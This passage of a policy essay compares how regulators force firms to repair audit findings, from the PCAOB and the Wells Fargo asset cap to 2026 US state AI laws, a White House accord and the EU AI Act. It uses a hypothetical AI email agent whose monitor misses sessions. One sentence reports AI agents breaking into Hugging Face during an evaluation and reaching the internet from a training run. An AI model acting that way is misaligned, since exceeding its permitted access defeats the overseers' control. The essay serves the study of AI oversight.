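| Change | A new rule that a specialist must review every large valuation | Last year's training course again |
| Relevance | The firm found that its auditors lacked valuation skills, and the rule addresses this | A general course on being sceptical |
| Design | The software won't let a partner sign until the specialist has | An optional checklist |
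| Implementation | Every office has followed the rule since March | One office is trying it out |
| Execution and effectiveness | The firm checked 30 recent audits and found proper tests in 28 | Nobody has checked |

These criteria require more than a promise, but the standard is fairly low. A favourable decision means the firm has shown "substantial, good-faith progress", and a long-term change may still be unfinished if the firm is meeting its milestones. An investor who sees no published criticism therefore can't tell whether the firm had a sound system all along, repaired a bad one or is still repairing one.

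The threat of publication is easy to carry out. Publishing doesn't interrupt any audits, and a firm can avoid it by fixing the problems. The disadvantage is that investors rely on the firm's audits for at least a year without knowing about the weakness, and they may wait much longer to find out. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008, the first time it had done this to one of the four largest audit firms. Anyone who chose Deloitte in the three years between would have wanted to know about them. But if a regulator published at once, it would have nothing left to threaten, and the firm would have less reason to hurry.

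It is unclear how well the threat works. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* that PCAOB staff saw audit quality improve across a broad range of firms in 2025. The private year may have helped, but so may inspections, past fines, or firms dropping their most difficult clients. The PCAOB also has an interest in showing that its oversight works.

### The bank that could not grow

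To meet sales targets, employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, ordered it to stop growing. The cap on its assets was $1.95 trillion, according to *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal* (Schroeder and Anand, 2025). The bank could still lend and take deposits, but if one part of it grew, another had to shrink.

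To have the cap lifted, the bank had to adopt and carry out programmes to improve governance and risk management, and have an outside reviewer examine the result. In early 2019 the bank expected to be free of the cap by the end of that year, but the cap stayed in place until June 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025) adds that the Fed examined the outside reviews and also made its own assessment of the bank. The Fed's vote to lift the cap was unanimous, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Other parts of the 2018 order stay in force until the bank meets their conditions.

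By a rough calculation, the delay cost Wells Fargo about $20 billion in profit over seven years. This assumes that, without the cap, the bank would have grown by 4 per cent a year and earned 1 per cent a year on the extra assets. JPMorgan Chase, a larger rival, grew faster than that, from about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2017 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024. On these assumptions, Wells Fargo would have been about $80 billion short of its uncapped size after one year and about $620 billion short after seven. Unlike a one-off fine or published criticism, the cap therefore cost the bank more each year.

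The cap also hurt people outside the bank. In April 2020 the Fed had to loosen it so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses hit by the pandemic. A regulator that restricts a large supplier of anything useful should expect to need a similar exception.

FindKnowDo's *FRB Lifts Asset Growth Restrictions on Wells Fargo following Management Reforms* quotes Fed governor Michael Barr, who credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision. Barr had led the Fed's supervision of banks until earlier that year, so he was partly judging his own work. The bank's relief is easier to believe, since Wells Fargo (2025) announced a special award for its employees together with the end of the cap.

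Critics thought the cap was too weak. In 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Fed to make Wells Fargo separate its ordinary banking from its Wall Street business, because new failures kept coming to light. In December 2022, almost five years into the cap, the federal consumer finance regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and accounts. Some of that harm was older than the cap, but the critics had a point. A limit on growth can't replace an interim measure, because it gives managers a reason to repair the bank but doesn't protect existing customers in the meantime.

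The cap's great strength was that it stayed in place by default. The Fed didn't have to justify it again each year, and it remained in force after the bank missed its 2019 target. An AI regulator could copy this by letting a developer keep its present service but add no customers, permissions or new models until an outsider has verified a repair. No AI law described below has a rule quite like this.

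### One finding under the new AI rules

Suppose a developer's published safety policy promises to monitor every session in which its AI agent can use a customer's email account. In 2029, when all the laws below should apply, an auditor finds that the monitor misses one session in ten. This example shows who could make the developer fix the monitor.

#### Illinois

Illinois comes closest to a general duty to be audited. Governor Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Yearly audits begin a year later. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor examines whether a large developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks, then reports any failures and makes recommendations. The results must be published, according to JURIST's *Illinois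 governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

The auditor could report the monitoring gap because the developer had promised to monitor every session, but the developer would not have to follow her recommendation to repair the monitor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and the state's Attorney General enforces the law. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than the penalty.

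Publication also works differently here than for audit firms. If the results come out whether or not the developer has repaired the fault, publication penalizes the developer for the fault but gives it less reason to make the repair quickly.

#### California and New York

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* says the laws are meant to keep AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology, but they don't prevent this if a company hires no auditor.

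If a developer orders an audit covered by AB 1405, the report must list remediation measures for each deficiency, according to Mondaq. The auditor must keep the report and its evidence for at least ten years. The developer may have a reason to order an audit, since SB 813 makes one "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. It is unclear how much protection this offers. If the developer ignored the listed measures, the same report might be used against it in court.

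Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom gave a state agency until 16 November to advise him on further measures, including a government-verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models. Even with such a switch, someone would have to decide who may use it, on what evidence, and what the developer must show before switching the model back on.

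New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the New York Act does not require annual outside audits. New York officials might therefore not hear about the monitor until an unmonitored agent had caused damage. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move away from relying on developers' self-reporting, which is still the basis of the New York law.

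#### The White House accord

In the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to respond to what auditors find, which the state laws mostly do not require. The accord's text, as quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, requires the internal team to make sure that "any issues are remediated" and the board committee to oversee this.

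Under the accord, the developer's board committee should hear about the monitor and have it repaired. But no outsider can overrule the committee if it decides that one session in ten is acceptable. The quoted text sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to test the repaired monitor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. The signatories accept that turning the steps into law later "may make sense".

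#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers, but they cover fewer cases than one might expect. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell the companies that distribute the system and, where applicable, those that use it. If the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

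Under Article 79, a national authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach, orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law requires it. If the provider doesn't do enough, the authority must restrict the system or take it off the national market. Other countries and the European Commission can object within a set time. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified.

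An email agent would be high-risk if the developer offered it for a purpose on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, but it isn't high-risk in itself. Even then, Article 20 has no effect yet, because the duties for systems on that list now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. Article 79 already applies, but until those dates an authority has few requirements to enforce against a high-risk system.

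Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as the one inside the email agent. The Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue and make the provider's commitments binding.

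The Commission probably wouldn't consider a recall over a missed email session unless it were part of a bigger problem. The words "withdraw" and "recall" also suit a model on the market better than one in training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and in September they reached the internet from a training run. A regulator that could act only after release would have been too late for both incidents.

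#### What each set of rules requires

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Rules | Outside audit | Response to findings | Deadline for the fix | Verification of the fix | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems; main duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | For some systems; many providers assess themselves | Yes | "Immediately"; at most 15 working days after an authority's order | The authority judges whether the company has done enough | Yes, national authorities |
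| EU, general-purpose models; enforceable since August 2026 | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | Yes, if the Commission asks | None fixed in Article 93 | The Commission can monitor compliance | Yes, the Commission |
| Illinois SB 315; audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | The auditor recommends, and the Attorney General can seek penalties | Apparently none | Perhaps the next yearly audit | Apparently none |
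| California SB 813 and AB 1405; auditors must register by January 2029 | Voluntary | The report lists repairs | None | None | None; the state is studying a kill switch |
| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | No | No audit findings to answer | None for audit findings | None for audit findings | Apparently none |
| White House accord; signed September 2026 | Promised | Promised | None | No separate check of the repair | None |

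Only the EU rules both require a response to audit findings and give an outside body the power to stop a deployment. The officials who have stopped an AI service so far, in Italy and California, used general powers over personal data and driving permits rather than AI laws. In an emergency, a regulator with a suitable existing power may therefore be more useful than a new AI office that can only ask for reports.

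The AI rules are weakest on verification. The Fed made Wells Fargo pay for an outside review of its repairs, and then did its own check of the bank. Under most of the AI rules, the developer in the example could announce that its monitor now covers every session, and nobody would have to test this claim before the next audit, if there is one.

### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses her

All these arrangements depend on an auditor who is willing to report the gap, and she may hesitate if the developer pays her. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire somebody else the next year. An auditor who charges $1 million a year and hopes to stay for five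 years has $4 million in future fees at stake when she writes her first report.

California's rules deal with other conflicts of interest. Auditors may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement, and they may not audit their own earlier work. Their firms may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. These rules are useful, but they also leave the developer to choose and pay the auditor.

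The accord covers independence in much less detail. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes a firm that helps design a developer's controls, then agrees to a narrow review and issues a favourable report on them. Customers might mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that require accredited assessors. Her example is still a fair test, and the accord, as she describes it, would allow such an arrangement.

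Desai also wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start, and to have another party review the quality of their work. She points to a new product from the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC (a company that insures and certifies AI agents). It combines an established security examination with technical tests repeated every quarter. Both organisations have a commercial interest in demand for such checks. Quarterly tests suit a fast-changing product better than a yearly audit does, but they leave open who should choose the assessor.

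Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would make people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. They also want standard contracts, so that developers can't shop for the auditor with the easiest terms. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The separate fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would change both who pays auditors and who chooses them.

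A smaller step would be to follow American company law, which since 2002 has required a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, to hire a listed company's financial auditor. Under the accord, the board committee receives the auditor's reports, but the quoted text doesn't let it choose the auditor. Giving it that choice would be easy and would take the decision away from whoever is responsible for the next release, though directors who own the company's shares would still have something to lose from a bad report.

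### Auditing the auditors

Someone should check the auditor's work, however she is appointed. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They hope that a private organisation could change its methods faster than a government department. Some contributors work for AI assessors, so the proposals would subject them to this oversight as well as enlarge their market.

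An inspector could take a sample of last year's AI audits and repeat parts of them. For the email agent, she might rerun the auditor's comparison of sessions with monitoring records and ask who proposed any changes to the draft report. She could then establish whether the auditor did the work as claimed, but she couldn't easily decide whether missing one session in ten is acceptable, because auditors have no agreed criterion.

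California will have part of this system when its registry opens in 2027. The state can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer cases to the Attorney General. These powers resemble licensing more than inspection, because they mainly help after someone has noticed a bad audit. An inspector could at least examine the ten years of stored evidence.

A new body could also lose its powers. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule, adopted only in 2024, that would have made the largest audit firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants requirements that fit each firm's risks and match international standards more closely (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities*). Dropping the rule may be a sensible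 way to save money, but it also shows that an AI oversight body whose standards need government approval could become stricter or more lenient after an election.

An oversight body's power to compel a fix also depends partly on how it is funded. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding a contract. A body that relied on voluntary gifts from AI developers would be in a much weaker position, because the developers could stop giving.

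### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Another proposal is to place the auditor inside the company for months. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, partly so that the world could check whether a promised slowdown was real. The evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish their findings, and METR's team began work there in October.

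Critics objected quickly. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who also directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This can happen even to an honest evaluator. After six months of lunches with the engineer who built the monitor, she may accept his explanation for the missing sessions a little sooner than a stranger would.

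Federal bank examiners worked inside Wells Fargo for years before its sales scandal became public, which gives some reason for concern. Their agency later admitted that they had learned in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices and had not followed them up properly. Friendship with bank staff may not have been the cause, since examiners can also be overworked or timid, but working inside the bank clearly wasn't enough to ensure that they followed up.

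One decent reply is that an auditor who stays outside misses a great deal. Chiodo's own advice supports this. He says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that she most needs access to people. She would find it difficult to have long conversations with engineers and remain a stranger to them. Another decent reply is that familiarity can be limited. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants but normally moves them after seven years at most. An AI evaluator could rotate every six months, and a colleague who has never met the staff could read her evidence and write the grade.

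Edwards and Chiodo also distrust Anthropic's right to redact reports. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, even though Amodei says the company couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable. A description of the monitor's gap, for example, would embarrass the developer and be useful to an attacker, so the developer could cut it either for security or to avoid embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter version. Someone outside management could then compare the two.

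Staffing is harder to solve. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors can't audit a role that none of them understands. METR's six people at Anthropic can't cover every role in a large AI company, so they have to choose what to examine and may miss problems elsewhere.

In his order, Governor Newsom asks whether California should place state-approved auditors inside the leading developers. These auditors might have the same friendships and shortage of experts, but a developer could find it harder to remove them. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If METR finds a gap in Anthropic's monitoring, it can publish the finding, but Anthropic decides when to repair the monitor and whether to keep the agents running in the meantime.
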